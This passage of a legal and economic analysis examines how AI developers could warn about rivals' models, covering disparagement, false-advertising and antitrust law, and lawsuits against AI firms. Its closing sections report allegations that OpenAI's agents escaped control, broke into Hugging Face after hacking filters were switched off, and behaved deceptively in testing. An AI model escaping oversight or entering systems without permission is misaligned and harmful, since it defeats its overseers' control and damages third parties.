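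Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to oversee the company. Under Delaware law, which governs many large US companies, they must show that the directors acted in bad faith, either by setting up no system to monitor a central risk or by knowingly ignoring signs of trouble. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let such a claim proceed against the directors of an ice-cream maker after contaminated products killed three people, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A rival's warning that reached the board and got no response would be an obvious sign of trouble. But food safety is a matter of legal compliance, and Delaware courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for ignoring commercial risks. No statute requires a developer to heed a rival, so its directors could argue that they broke no law and made a business decision. Any damages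 would normally go to the company, so the hospital and the patient's family would have to rely on their own lawsuit.

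## Legal and economic theory: what a rival risks and gains by warning

The developer can sue the rival as soon as the developer loses a sale because of the warning, while the hospital in the earlier example can sue only after an attack has hurt someone. So the first lawsuit to follow a public warning may well be against the company that issued it.

A rival has no duty to speak, and a company that cares about profit will keep quiet if it expects a warning to reduce its profit. A rival that warns risks a lawsuit from the developer it warns about, antitrust trouble if it acts together with other companies, and a hostile test of its next model. It might gain the developer's customers, even if the warning is false.

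### Disparagement and false advertising

The most obvious claim against the rival is product disparagement. In most states the developer would have to prove that the rival made a false statement of fact about the model, that the rival knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, and that the developer lost particular sales because of it. A hospital chain that cancelled its contract could explain why, but the developer would struggle to show that the warning caused a few months of slow subscription growth.

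The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, gives the developer an easier claim. It forbids false or misleading statements of fact about another company's product in "commercial advertising or promotion". The developer doesn't have to prove that the rival knew the statement was false, so the rival can be liable for an honest mistake. A court can order the rival to stop and to pay the developer's losses, sometimes tripled.

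The Act also makes it risky for a company to cite its own tests. If a rival advertises that its tests prove a model dangerous, the model's developer can win by showing that the tests don't prove it, even if nobody knows whether the model is safe. A federal appeals court applied this rule in *Castrol v. Quaker State* (1992), a dispute over which motor oil protected engines better.

Whether a warning counts as advertising depends largely on how the rival uses it. A technical report on a research website probably doesn't count, while the same findings in a sales presentation to the developer's customers probably do. A post by the rival's chief executive, who has a competing model to sell and millions of followers, is harder to classify.

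### Facts, opinions and scientific conclusions

Both claims require a statement that someone could prove false. "This model is not ready for release" is close to an opinion, while "This model wrote working code to shut down a hospital network in 31 of 100 attempts" is a factual claim others can check. Courts can define opinion broadly. AT&T had accused another telecom company, Fiberwave, of illegal kickbacks, and a Texas judge ruled that AT&T's statements were opinions because nobody could objectively verify them (Bloomberg Law, *AT&T Defeats Texas Defamation Claims in Email Integrity Attack*, 2026).

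A cautious lawyer would therefore tell the rival to keep its warning vague, but a vague warning would do little to help the hospital's negligence case.

In *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), the Supreme Court protected a tester that had published a checkable error. *Consumer Reports* had written that the sound of instruments played through a Bose loudspeaker tended to wander "about the room". The trial judge found that the sound moved only along the wall between the speakers, and that the engineer responsible must have known this. The Supreme Court ruled that the evidence did not clearly show a knowing or reckless falsehood, and that appeal judges must check this for themselves. The precedent reassures testers, but the magazine's publisher did not compete with Bose. The Court also left open whether this demanding standard applies to every disparagement claim.

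*ONY v. Cornerstone* (2013) is closer to a dispute between developers. ONY made a drug that helps premature babies breathe. A competitor paid for a study, published in a medical journal, which concluded that babies given ONY's drug were more likely to die. ONY sued under the Lanham Act and state law, arguing that the researchers had left out important data. The federal appeals court in New York dismissed the case. It held that a scientific conclusion about a disputed question is not false advertising if the researchers draw it from genuine data and accurately describe the data and their methods. The court also allowed the competitor to use accurate summaries of the article in its marketing.

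Another appeals court was less lenient in *Eastman Chemical v. PlastiPure* (2014). PlastiPure had told customers that Eastman's plastic released chemicals that act like oestrogen. A jury found the claims false, and the court upheld an order barring PlastiPure from making them in advertising. PlastiPure relied on *ONY*, but the judges said that sales material does not give readers the data and context that a journal article does.

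A rival is therefore safest if it publishes its data, methods and commercial interest in a technical paper and keeps the finding out of its sales pitch. But a full description of how to make a model attack hospitals would also help criminals, so the most dangerous findings are the riskiest to document in public.

### The testing contract

A developer would probably give rivals access to an unreleased model only under a contract, and the contract might forbid them to publish what they find. If a rival breaks that promise, neither the truth of its findings nor the First Amendment is a defence. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed a political adviser to sue newspapers that had printed his name after promising to keep it secret, even though what they printed was true.

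Software companies already restrict testers in this way. Oracle's licences, for example, have long forbidden customers from publishing performance tests of its databases without permission. A court might refuse to enforce a promise to stay silent about a serious danger to the public, but a rival could not count on that.

Musk's plan would therefore need a clause that lets the tester go public, perhaps after telling the developer and waiting a fixed number of days. The clause would also have to cover trade secrets, since a useful report might reveal how the model works. A developer that wanted good publicity from cross-testing without the risk could sign a contract that lacks such a clause.

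### X's lawsuits against its critics

Musk wants companies to warn the public about one another's products, but his social network, X, has sued organisations that criticised it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, had used software to collect posts from X in bulk and published reports on hate speech there. X claimed that collecting the posts broke its terms of service, and sought compensation for the advertisers it lost after the reports came out. It did not sue for disparagement, which would have required it to prove the reports false.

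A federal judge in California dismissed the case on 25 March 2024. Several civil liberties groups had supported the Center, arguing that companies should not be able to use contract claims to punish criticism and recover for the damage it does to their reputation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp's Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*. X appealed. At a hearing on 30 September 2026, one appeal judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that anyone could be liable for publishing true information (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*). The appeal was still undecided after the hearing.

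X has done better against Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, which reported in 2023 that advertisements for well-known brands had appeared beside pro-Nazi posts. X said that Media Matters had manufactured these pairings by following only extremists and big brands, then reloading the page until they appeared together. AI safety testers similarly try thousands of unusual requests to find a rare failure, and a developer could complain that no ordinary customer would see the result.

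In August 2024 a federal judge in Texas refused to dismiss X's claims against Media Matters for disparagement and for interfering with its business relations (Law & Crime, *'Sufficient allegations'*). He had planned a trial for April 2025 but later moved it to February 2026. In April 2026, more than two years after X sued, he was still deciding what Media Matters had to disclose, and he ordered it to hand over lists of its employees and information about its editorial process (Brewer 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*). A rival that published a warning could expect similar demands for its test records and its executives' messages.

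X is also suing Media Matters in Ireland. A California judge had blocked that suit, but an appeals court lifted the order in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to object (Varona (2025), in *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*).

The government can add to the pressure. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, demanded documents from Media Matters after the group criticized X. A federal judge blocked the demand in August 2025, finding that the agency had probably acted with "retaliatory animus". The FTC later settled and withdrew the demand. This account comes from *Fight, Don't Fold* by Carusone, who has a stake in the dispute as president of Media Matters but quotes the court.

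None of these rulings ordered a critic to pay X damages. But even a critic who never loses can spend years in court, and the free-speech group FIRE describes the Media Matters case as a strategic lawsuit against public participation, or SLAPP, meant to make criticism expensive. A large developer could afford such a case far more easily than a nonprofit, but it would have weaker legal protection. California's law against SLAPPs, which helped the Center get X's case dismissed, does not cover most statements a company makes about a competitor's product to sell its own.

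### ASME v. Hydrolevel

Businesses sometimes lie about the safety of a competitor's product, and the best-known American example involved a respected safety organisation. McDonnell & Miller had for decades dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low, which can otherwise make the boiler overheat or explode. In the mid-1960s a small company, Hydrolevel, began selling a version with a short time delay, so that bubbles and surges in the water would not shut the boiler down needlessly. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won the business of Brooklyn Union Gas, which had bought from McDonnell & Miller for several years.

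John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) subcommittee that interpreted the part of the society's boiler code covering these devices. The code was advisory, but 46 states had adopted it. James and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer, and together they planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a delay met the code. James and Hardin helped draft the letter, and another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it.

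ASME passed the letter to Hardin to answer, unaware that he had helped to write it. He wrote in reply that a delay gave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. He labelled the reply unofficial, so the rest of the subcommittee did not have to review it, and an ASME employee signed it on the society's letterhead. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used the reply to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's device broke the code.

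Hydrolevel found out several months later and demanded a correction. ASME answered that a delay was acceptable as long as the fuel stopped before the water reached the lowest visible point on the gauge. The correction did not bring the customers back. Hoke (2011), in *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior*, writes that many still believed the device violated the code, and that Hydrolevel never gained enough business to survive. James's part became public a few years later at a Senate hearing. Hydrolevel sued all three organisations under antitrust law but went bankrupt before the trial.

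McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and the insurer for $75,000. ASME refused to settle, arguing that it was not responsible for what its volunteers had done without permission. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982). It held that an organisation is liable for antitrust violations by people who appear to speak for it, even if it did not approve the violation and gained nothing from it. ASME had lent Hardin its reputation and was in the best position to stop him from abusing it. The judgment against ASME was $4.5 million, according to Hoke. Companies that win antitrust cases can recover three times their losses.

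If McDonnell & Miller had sent the same letter under its own name, customers would probably have recognised it as a competitor's complaint. They believed it because it appeared to come from a neutral body. A joint standards body for AI, such as the one OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were reportedly exploring, would have the same kind of authority. It would need to prevent one developer's employees from ruling alone on another's model, or it could have to pay damages if those employees acted dishonestly.

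### A warning by one company and an agreement among several

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer that tests a rival's model, decides on its own that the model is dangerous and publishes the result has not made an agreement. There would clearly be one if five developers jointly decided to keep a model off the market until its maker satisfied them.

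Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal without weighing the benefits. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that the outcome for developers that agreed to slow down together would depend on which treatment applied, because a safety motive is unlikely to save an agreement whose only purpose is to restrict output. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court similarly refused to let engineers ban competitive bidding because they claimed low prices would lead to unsafe buildings.

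In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Nicholas Felstead of the Center for Law & AI Risk compares the antitrust risk of four ways developers could respond when a model fails a danger test. He sees little risk if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, even under heavy public pressure, but considerable risk if developers contract to pause together. They could instead each sign up with the same independent auditor and promise to pause when it reports that any of their models has failed. That might still restrict output, though the auditor's independence would help their defence. If a statute requires the pause, complying with it does not violate antitrust law.

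On this analysis, Musk's plan is fairly safe as long as the developers agree only to test and each company remains free to publish, stay silent or release. It would become riskier if the regular calls he wants led to an understanding that no company releases a model until its rivals are satisfied. Early access could also reveal when a competitor plans to launch and what its model can do. Felstead notes that exchanging such information may weaken competition even without a formal agreement.

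Customers who act on a warning together face a similar danger. X sued a group of brands over what it called an advertising boycott, and in July 2026 it dropped its claims against the World Federation of Advertisers. *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit* (Perlman, 2026) reported in November that a lower court had dismissed the case against the brands and that X had appealed. A hospital can safely decide by itself to stop using a model, but its managers would want legal advice before organising other hospitals to do the same.

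### Proposed protections

In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) thinks that most joint safety work would probably survive in court, and that fear of an investigation does more harm than the law itself. Felstead suggests that this fear may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic limited their 2025 tests of each other's models to publicly released ones.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already helps by guaranteeing that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government can also limit any damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. A contract for developers to test one another's models would probably qualify, but a promise to withhold a dangerous model would not, because the Act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Felstead wants Congress to add a narrow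 exception for temporary, reviewable pauses that respond to a specific danger. Holland & Knight also finds the Act's protection only partial and advises companies to involve the government and consider asking for new legislation.

Felstead's other model is a 2015 statute that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaching antitrust law. A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would do the same for information about the risks of advanced AI. Even without new legislation, the Justice Department and the FTC could replace the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. The Justice Department could also review a particular plan in advance. But guidance would not stop private companies from suing, and a later administration could change it.

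All these protections concern antitrust law, so a developer could still sue a rival for disparagement, false advertising or breach of contract. Holland & Knight points out that Amodei's embedded evaluators avoid much of the antitrust problem, since a developer can invite them without coordinating with its competitors.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to keep quiet

Suppose a warning would move $400 million of profit from the developer to its competitors, and the rival that issues it expects to lose $120 million through lawsuits and retaliation. If that rival sells the only close substitute and gains $300 million of this profit, it will want to warn even if the danger is doubtful, unless the chance of exposure makes lying much more expensive. If four competitors share the profit equally, each gains only $100 million, less than the $120 million it would expect to lose by warning, so each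 would rather let another take the risk.

These invented figures suggest that false alarms are most tempting when two developers compete closely for the same customers. A rival gains most by raising one just before a model's launch, when customers are choosing and nobody else has had time to repeat the test. Hydrolevel's experience suggests that a correction a few months later may do little for the victim.

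Companies have more reason to stay silent if they expect to test each other's models repeatedly. A developer that criticises a rival's model may soon have its own model tested by that rival. If both learn that a harsh report brings another in return, they may soften their reports without discussing it. An explicit deal to suppress findings could violate antitrust law, but courts generally do not treat unspoken accommodation between competitors as an agreement.

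A rival may also hesitate to warn because its own model has the same flaw. Leading developers use similar training methods, so a trick that defeats one company's restrictions may well defeat another's. A rival that announces that no company should release a model with this weakness must then meet that standard itself. If its model later injures someone in the same way, the announcement will also show that it had notice of the flaw.

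The rival can use what it learned without warning the public. It can fix the flaw in its own model and advertise the improvement, or report the problem privately to the developer and ask for similar discretion in return. A private report may be the best outcome if the developer fixes the flaw, but if it does not, the public remains unaware of the problem.

### How far to believe a warning

Suppose testers examine 1,000 new models, of which 100 are unsafe, and flag 80 of the unsafe ones. If they also wrongly flag 10% of the 900 safe models, they raise 90 false alarms, and 80 of their 170 warnings, or 47%, are correct. If commercial rivalry leads them to flag 40% of the safe models, they raise 360 false alarms, and only 18% of their warnings are correct.

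In general, if *u* is the share of models that are unsafe, *d* the share of unsafe models that testers flag, and *f* the share of safe models that they flag, the chance that a warning is right is

*ud* / (*ud* + (1 − *u*)*f*).

A warning can justify a delay even if it is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose an unsafe model would do $1 billion of harm and a $200 million repair would prevent it. Without a warning, the expected harm is $100 million, so the repair is not worth making. After a warning that is right about 47% of the time, the expected harm is $471 million, and the developer should make the repair. After a warning that is right about 18% of the time, the expected harm is $182 million, slightly less than the repair costs. In that last case, false alarms are common enough that a sensible developer would ignore the rival's warning, and a jury might agree with the developer.

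Withholding warnings also affects the calculation. If testers raise false alarms about 10% of safe models but withhold half the warnings they would otherwise have given about unsafe ones, they warn about only 40 of the 100 unsafe models. Their warnings are then right 31% of the time instead of 47%. The chance that a model without a warning is unsafe rises from 2.4% to 6.9%, so customers have little reason to take comfort from silence.

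### Making warnings more credible

Several changes could help, but some reduce the number of dangers that reach the public. The table starts from a tester that flags 80% of unsafe models and 40% of safe ones. The other figures are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Unsafe models that lead to a warning | Chance that a warning is right |
|---|---|---|
| One tester | 80% | 18% |
| Three independent testers, any of whom may warn | 99% | 12% |
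| Three independent testers, all of whom must agree | 51% | 47% |
| One tester, then an outside check that confirms 90% of true findings and 10% of false ones | 72% | 67% |
| One tester that fears penalties and flags 40% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones | 40% | 31% |

More testers do not necessarily make a warning more credible. If any one of three rivals can raise the alarm, they will catch nearly every unsafe model but also object to most of the safe ones. If the public waits until all three agree, a warning becomes as reliable as one from the more careful tester in the first example, but nearly half of the unsafe models escape notice. The calculation assumes that the testers make unrelated mistakes. Three companies that use the same flawed test, or all want to delay the same competitor, provide little more evidence than one. For antitrust reasons, the companies would also have to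 avoid coordinating their warnings, which might help keep their judgements independent.

An outside check works best in this example because a second organisation can remove many false alarms without losing many true ones. The rival has to save its requests, the model's answers and the exact version it tested, and the developer has to keep that version available. Otherwise the developer can change the model and say that nobody can reproduce the problem. A failure that occurs once in thousands of attempts may be hard to reproduce even on the same version, so testers should report how often the failure occurred as well as the most alarming answer.

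Publishing the tests would let more people check them, but developers could then tune their models to pass them, a worry Musk himself has raised. Published tests for weapons or hacking could also help people do harm. For these tests, the rival could publish its method in general terms and give the details to a trusted body that repeats the work in private. That would reassure the public, but it might not satisfy a court that follows *ONY*, where the paper described its methods openly.

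Penalties deter honest testers as well as dishonest ones. In the last row of the table, fear of penalties makes warnings more accurate than the single tester's, but half of the dangers that tester would have reported go unreported. A better penalty would apply only to companies that lie or ignore obvious mistakes. The usual rule in disparagement cases comes close to this, but the Lanham Act can punish an honest mistake, so careful testers have more to fear from it. Neither kind of lawsuit works quickly. X's case against Media Matters has already lasted far longer than the week or two that a rival would have to test a model.

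### Whether developers would refuse the tests

Fear of creating evidence can discourage a developer from testing its own model, and the same fear applies to cross-testing. American courts usually let plaintiffs obtain relevant documents before a trial. A company can keep some internal legal advice confidential, but it normally loses that protection when it shares the material with an outsider, and a report written by a competitor would rarely qualify. The Supreme Court recognised a related problem in *Hydrolevel*, where it rejected a rule that would have made ASME liable only for conduct it had approved, partly because the rule would have given organisations a reason to remain ignorant.

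Refusing also has a drawback, because the developer gives up evidence that could help it in court. If it lets four rivals test its model and they find nothing, it can show a jury that it took more care than most companies do. A developer that is confident in its model therefore has good reason to accept, while one with private doubts may not want a competitor to put them in writing.

Customers should then become suspicious of any developer that refuses. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that this suspicion can force nearly every seller to reveal what it knows. The sellers with the best products disclose first, buyers lower their opinion of the rest, and the best of the remaining sellers then want to disclose too. But the argument works only if buyers have no other explanation for silence, and an AI developer could plausibly say that it is protecting trade secrets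 or avoiding antitrust trouble.

Congress could encourage cross-testing by forbidding plaintiffs to use the results in court. Developers would then have less reason to refuse, and rivals might report more candidly. But the hospital would lose the evidence it hoped would prove that the developer knew of the danger. A narrower rule could protect private reports about flaws that the developer repairs before release, but let plaintiffs use any warning it ignores. A developer that expected to fix whatever its rivals found would then have little to fear from the tests, though one that planned to release its model regardless would still be better off refusing them.

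## Court records: what lawsuits against AI developers have shown

By October 2026, OpenAI alone faced dozens of private lawsuits, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), and several governments had also sued it. The best-known cases against AI developers have settled, failed because the plaintiff sued too late, or only just begun. They are better evidence of which claims can survive a judge's initial review than of which can win.

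| Case | What the plaintiff alleges | Filed | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A chatbot contributed to a boy's suicide | October 2024 | Settled after 15 months |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT contributed to a boy's suicide | August 2025 | No verdict reported after 15 months |
| *Musk v. OpenAI* | OpenAI broke a promise to remain a nonprofit | August 2024 | Musk lost after 21 months because he had sued too late |
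| *LASST v. OpenAI* | OpenAI's agents illegally broke into Hugging Face | September 2026 | No ruling reported |
| Eight separate state suits against OpenAI | OpenAI misled users about ChatGPT's safety | October 2026 | No ruling reported |
| *California v. OpenAI* | OpenAI tested models unsafely and misled the public about it | November 2026 | No ruling reported |

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

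Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months in intense conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. Garcia sued the company that made the app, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in federal court in Florida. Her claims included negligence, defective design, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices.

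Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida denied most of the defendants' request to dismiss these claims on 21 May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). As The Dispatch explains, a judge deciding such a request asks only whether the plaintiff could win if all the allegations were true. Conway therefore did not decide whether the app caused the boy's death.

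Her ruling on product liability attracted the most attention. The company argued that Character.AI was a service, and Conway accepted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products. But Garcia also complained that the company did not check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and programmed the characters to imitate human mannerisms. Conway ruled that the app was a product for claims about design defects like these, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations.

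The title of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* slightly overstates the decision. One trial judge was interpreting Florida law at a preliminary stage, and no other court has to follow her ruling.

Her distinction could weaken the hospital's case in the earlier example. If a rival warns that a model writes working attack code, the developer can argue that the harm came from the model's output, which is information and not a product. A warning that the developer has no system for blocking such requests is about design. A rival that wants its warning to help future plaintiffs should therefore describe the missing safeguard as well as the dangerous output.

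The company also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words because users have a right to receive speech. Conway let it make that argument on its users' behalf, but said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a language model's output is speech. The case settled before she decided the question.

Garcia first argued that the defendants owed her son a duty because they controlled the app, but Judge Conway found no authority for this. She still found that they owed a duty, because they had released a product that created a foreseeable risk they were able to control. In support, she cited the many allegations that they had known of the risk.

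The second point concerned Google, where Shazeer and De Freitas had worked on a chatbot model called LaMDA. Google refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. Garcia alleged that Character.AI grew out of this work and that Google later supplied computing services the app needed to run. Google replied that it had not made or distributed the app.

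To hold Google liable for helping Character Technologies, Garcia had to allege that Google actually knew about the wrongdoing, not just that it was careless in failing to know. Conway ruled that Google's internal reports on LaMDA, if they contained what Garcia alleged, could support the inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. The same reasoning could apply to cross-testing, where a developer that found a danger in a competitor's model, said nothing and kept selling that competitor computing power might become a defendant.

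The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026. Duffy reports for CNN that they also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The court filings did not disclose the settlement terms in any of the states involved, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). Other developers therefore learned that such a claim can survive a motion to dismiss, but not what the settlement cost.

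In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman was sceptical about the ruling's significance. He predicted that it would encourage more lawsuits, but thought early victories like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope. He also considered the opposite possibility, that plaintiffs' lawyers would overrun the AI industry. The settlement does not show which view is closer to the truth, since a company may pay to avoid a trial it expects to win.

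### Raine v. OpenAI and the pressure to launch

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court on 26 August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that OpenAI had technology to block users who sought copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If this is true, the parents could point to a safer design that OpenAI had already built, which would help with one of the harder parts of a design claim.

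The allegation closest to Musk's plan is the Raines' claim that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week so that it could launch on 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event. No court has found that this happened, but if a jury believed it, the plaintiffs would have evidence of both carelessness and the motive for it. A few more weeks of testing is a small burden compared with a death, and a company that cuts testing short to beat a competitor looks worse than one that overlooked a danger.

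The Raines would still have to connect the shorter tests to their son's death. They would need to show that the full testing programme would probably have revealed how the model behaved in long conversations with a suicidal teenager, and that OpenAI would then have changed the model. A rival's published warning about this behaviour would have made this easier, because the Raines could have pointed to a known flaw instead of guessing what OpenAI would have found.

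OpenAI's reported defence is mainly about causation. In a November 2025 filing, it said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that a full reading of his chats showed the chatbot had not caused his death. It also said he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts going back several years (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)).

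The number of similar cases has slowed the litigation. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI in California's state courts and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Coordination can save everyone money, but the pause added delay when GPT-4o was already almost two years old. A developer that releases a model this month will probably have replaced it before any jury considers that decision.

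Two lawsuits against OpenAI arose after Stein-Erik Soelberg, a ChatGPT user, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her executor sued in state court, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged Soelberg's delusions, and his estate sued separately in federal court. OpenAI asked the judge in the federal case to dismiss or pause it because of the state case, but he refused in April 2026. His ruling addressed whether two courts could handle related cases at the same time, not whether OpenAI was liable (Daily Journal, 2026). The state case is worth watching because Adams was not the one using ChatGPT, and victims like her cannot protect themselves by choosing a safer chatbot.

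Courts can act quickly when the danger is specific. In the same month, a woman who said her former partner had used ChatGPT to harass her obtained a temporary order within about a week of suing. It required OpenAI to keep his account blocked until a hearing in May (Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). But OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order required almost nothing new of it. Someone asking a judge to stop the release of a whole model would be seeking far more, and would usually have to show that the model threatened her in particular.

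### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk has tried to enforce a promise against a competitor. He helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million, and he says its leaders broke their promise to keep it a nonprofit. By the time he sued in August 2024, his company xAI was competing with OpenAI. Altman has described the case as an attempt to use the courts to slow down a competitor, according to Burnson's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

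Musk asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to stop OpenAI's conversion until the trial. She refused but offered to hold the trial sooner (Reuters' *Musk and OpenAI jury trial to begin in spring next year* (2025)). In January 2026 she decided that his case was strong enough to go to a jury (Atkins's *OpenAI, Microsoft Must Face Musk Fraud Fight In April Trial* (2026)). Shortly before the trial, Musk dropped his fraud claims, leaving only his claims that OpenAI had violated a charitable trust and that the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves.

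After three weeks of evidence, the jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. It found that he had known of the restructuring plans by 2021, more than three years before he sued (Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026)). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune (2026).

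The verdict in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was about timing, as the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* points out. Neither the judge nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had broken its promise or whether the promise was binding, so the verdict does not show that courts will refuse to enforce developers' safety promises.

Musk could get to trial because he had donated money, and charity law sometimes protects donors who gave for a particular purpose. A competitor that has only tested a model has no comparable claim, so his case doesn't show that a rival could have enforced a safety promise by suing earlier. The two companies could create such a claim in their testing contract by having the developer promise to repair serious flaws before release. The tester could then ask a judge to enforce that promise. But a contract that lets competitors delay each other's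 products would bring back the antitrust problem.

The deadline for suing matters somewhat for safety promises, because companies often abandon them gradually. A donor or investor who waits to see whether the company changes course may lose the right to sue. A rival's public warning could even cause the time limit to start running, since anyone who read it would struggle to claim later that they had not known. The deadline is usually less of a problem for injured people, because their time normally starts only when they are hurt.

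The case also shows that a developer that sues a rival over safety should expect scrutiny of its own motives and safety record. OpenAI countersued, accusing Musk of fraudulent business practices, and Gonzalez Rogers allowed those claims to proceed in August 2025 (Sophia 2025, *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court*). At the trial, OpenAI also argued that Musk did not deserve the court's help because he had tried to hire away its employees to build a competitor. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that the jurors never had to consider this argument.

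### Lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face led to a lawsuit eleven weeks later, brought by a nonprofit rather than by Hugging Face. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September, accusing it of breaking California's anti-hacking law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the claim that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents."

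LASST's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. It also alleges that OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block harmful hacking and then failed to supervise the agents closely (Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*). LASST wants a court to forbid OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and to order safer development practices. OpenAI told ABC News that the suit was "completely without merit" (*OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*).

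LASST's first difficulty will be showing that it can sue. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice it complains about. LASST says it had to divert resources from its normal work to explain the incident to regulators and the public. The California Supreme Court accepted in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organisation can qualify if it spends staff time responding to a threat to its mission. OpenAI may answer that explaining AI incidents to regulators is LASST's normal work.

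Hugging Face would not have this problem. The attackers reached five customer datasets, and the federal computer-crime statute lets victims sue over some kinds of damage and loss, as an article in Common Dreams points out. But Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to resolve the breach. It may have thought cooperation more useful than a lawsuit, especially because its business depends on good relations with AI developers. Other victims could make the same choice, which would let a developer escape liability even when it has clearly caused harm.

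Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to see whether its safety controls had violated consumer protection law (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to Altman with questions in September (Clough, 2026, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*). The press has reported civil suits and investigations, but no prosecution. Anthropic and Google disclosed unauthorised intrusions of their own, but LASST and California have sued only OpenAI.

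### California's case

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November, about four months after the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave deceptively and destructively, but removed safeguards during testing and did not monitor the tests properly. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. Bonta further accuses the company of breaking its internal policies and obstructing his investigation.

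OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are incidents OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that California seemed to be targeting it alone for a problem that all the major AI developers had found (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

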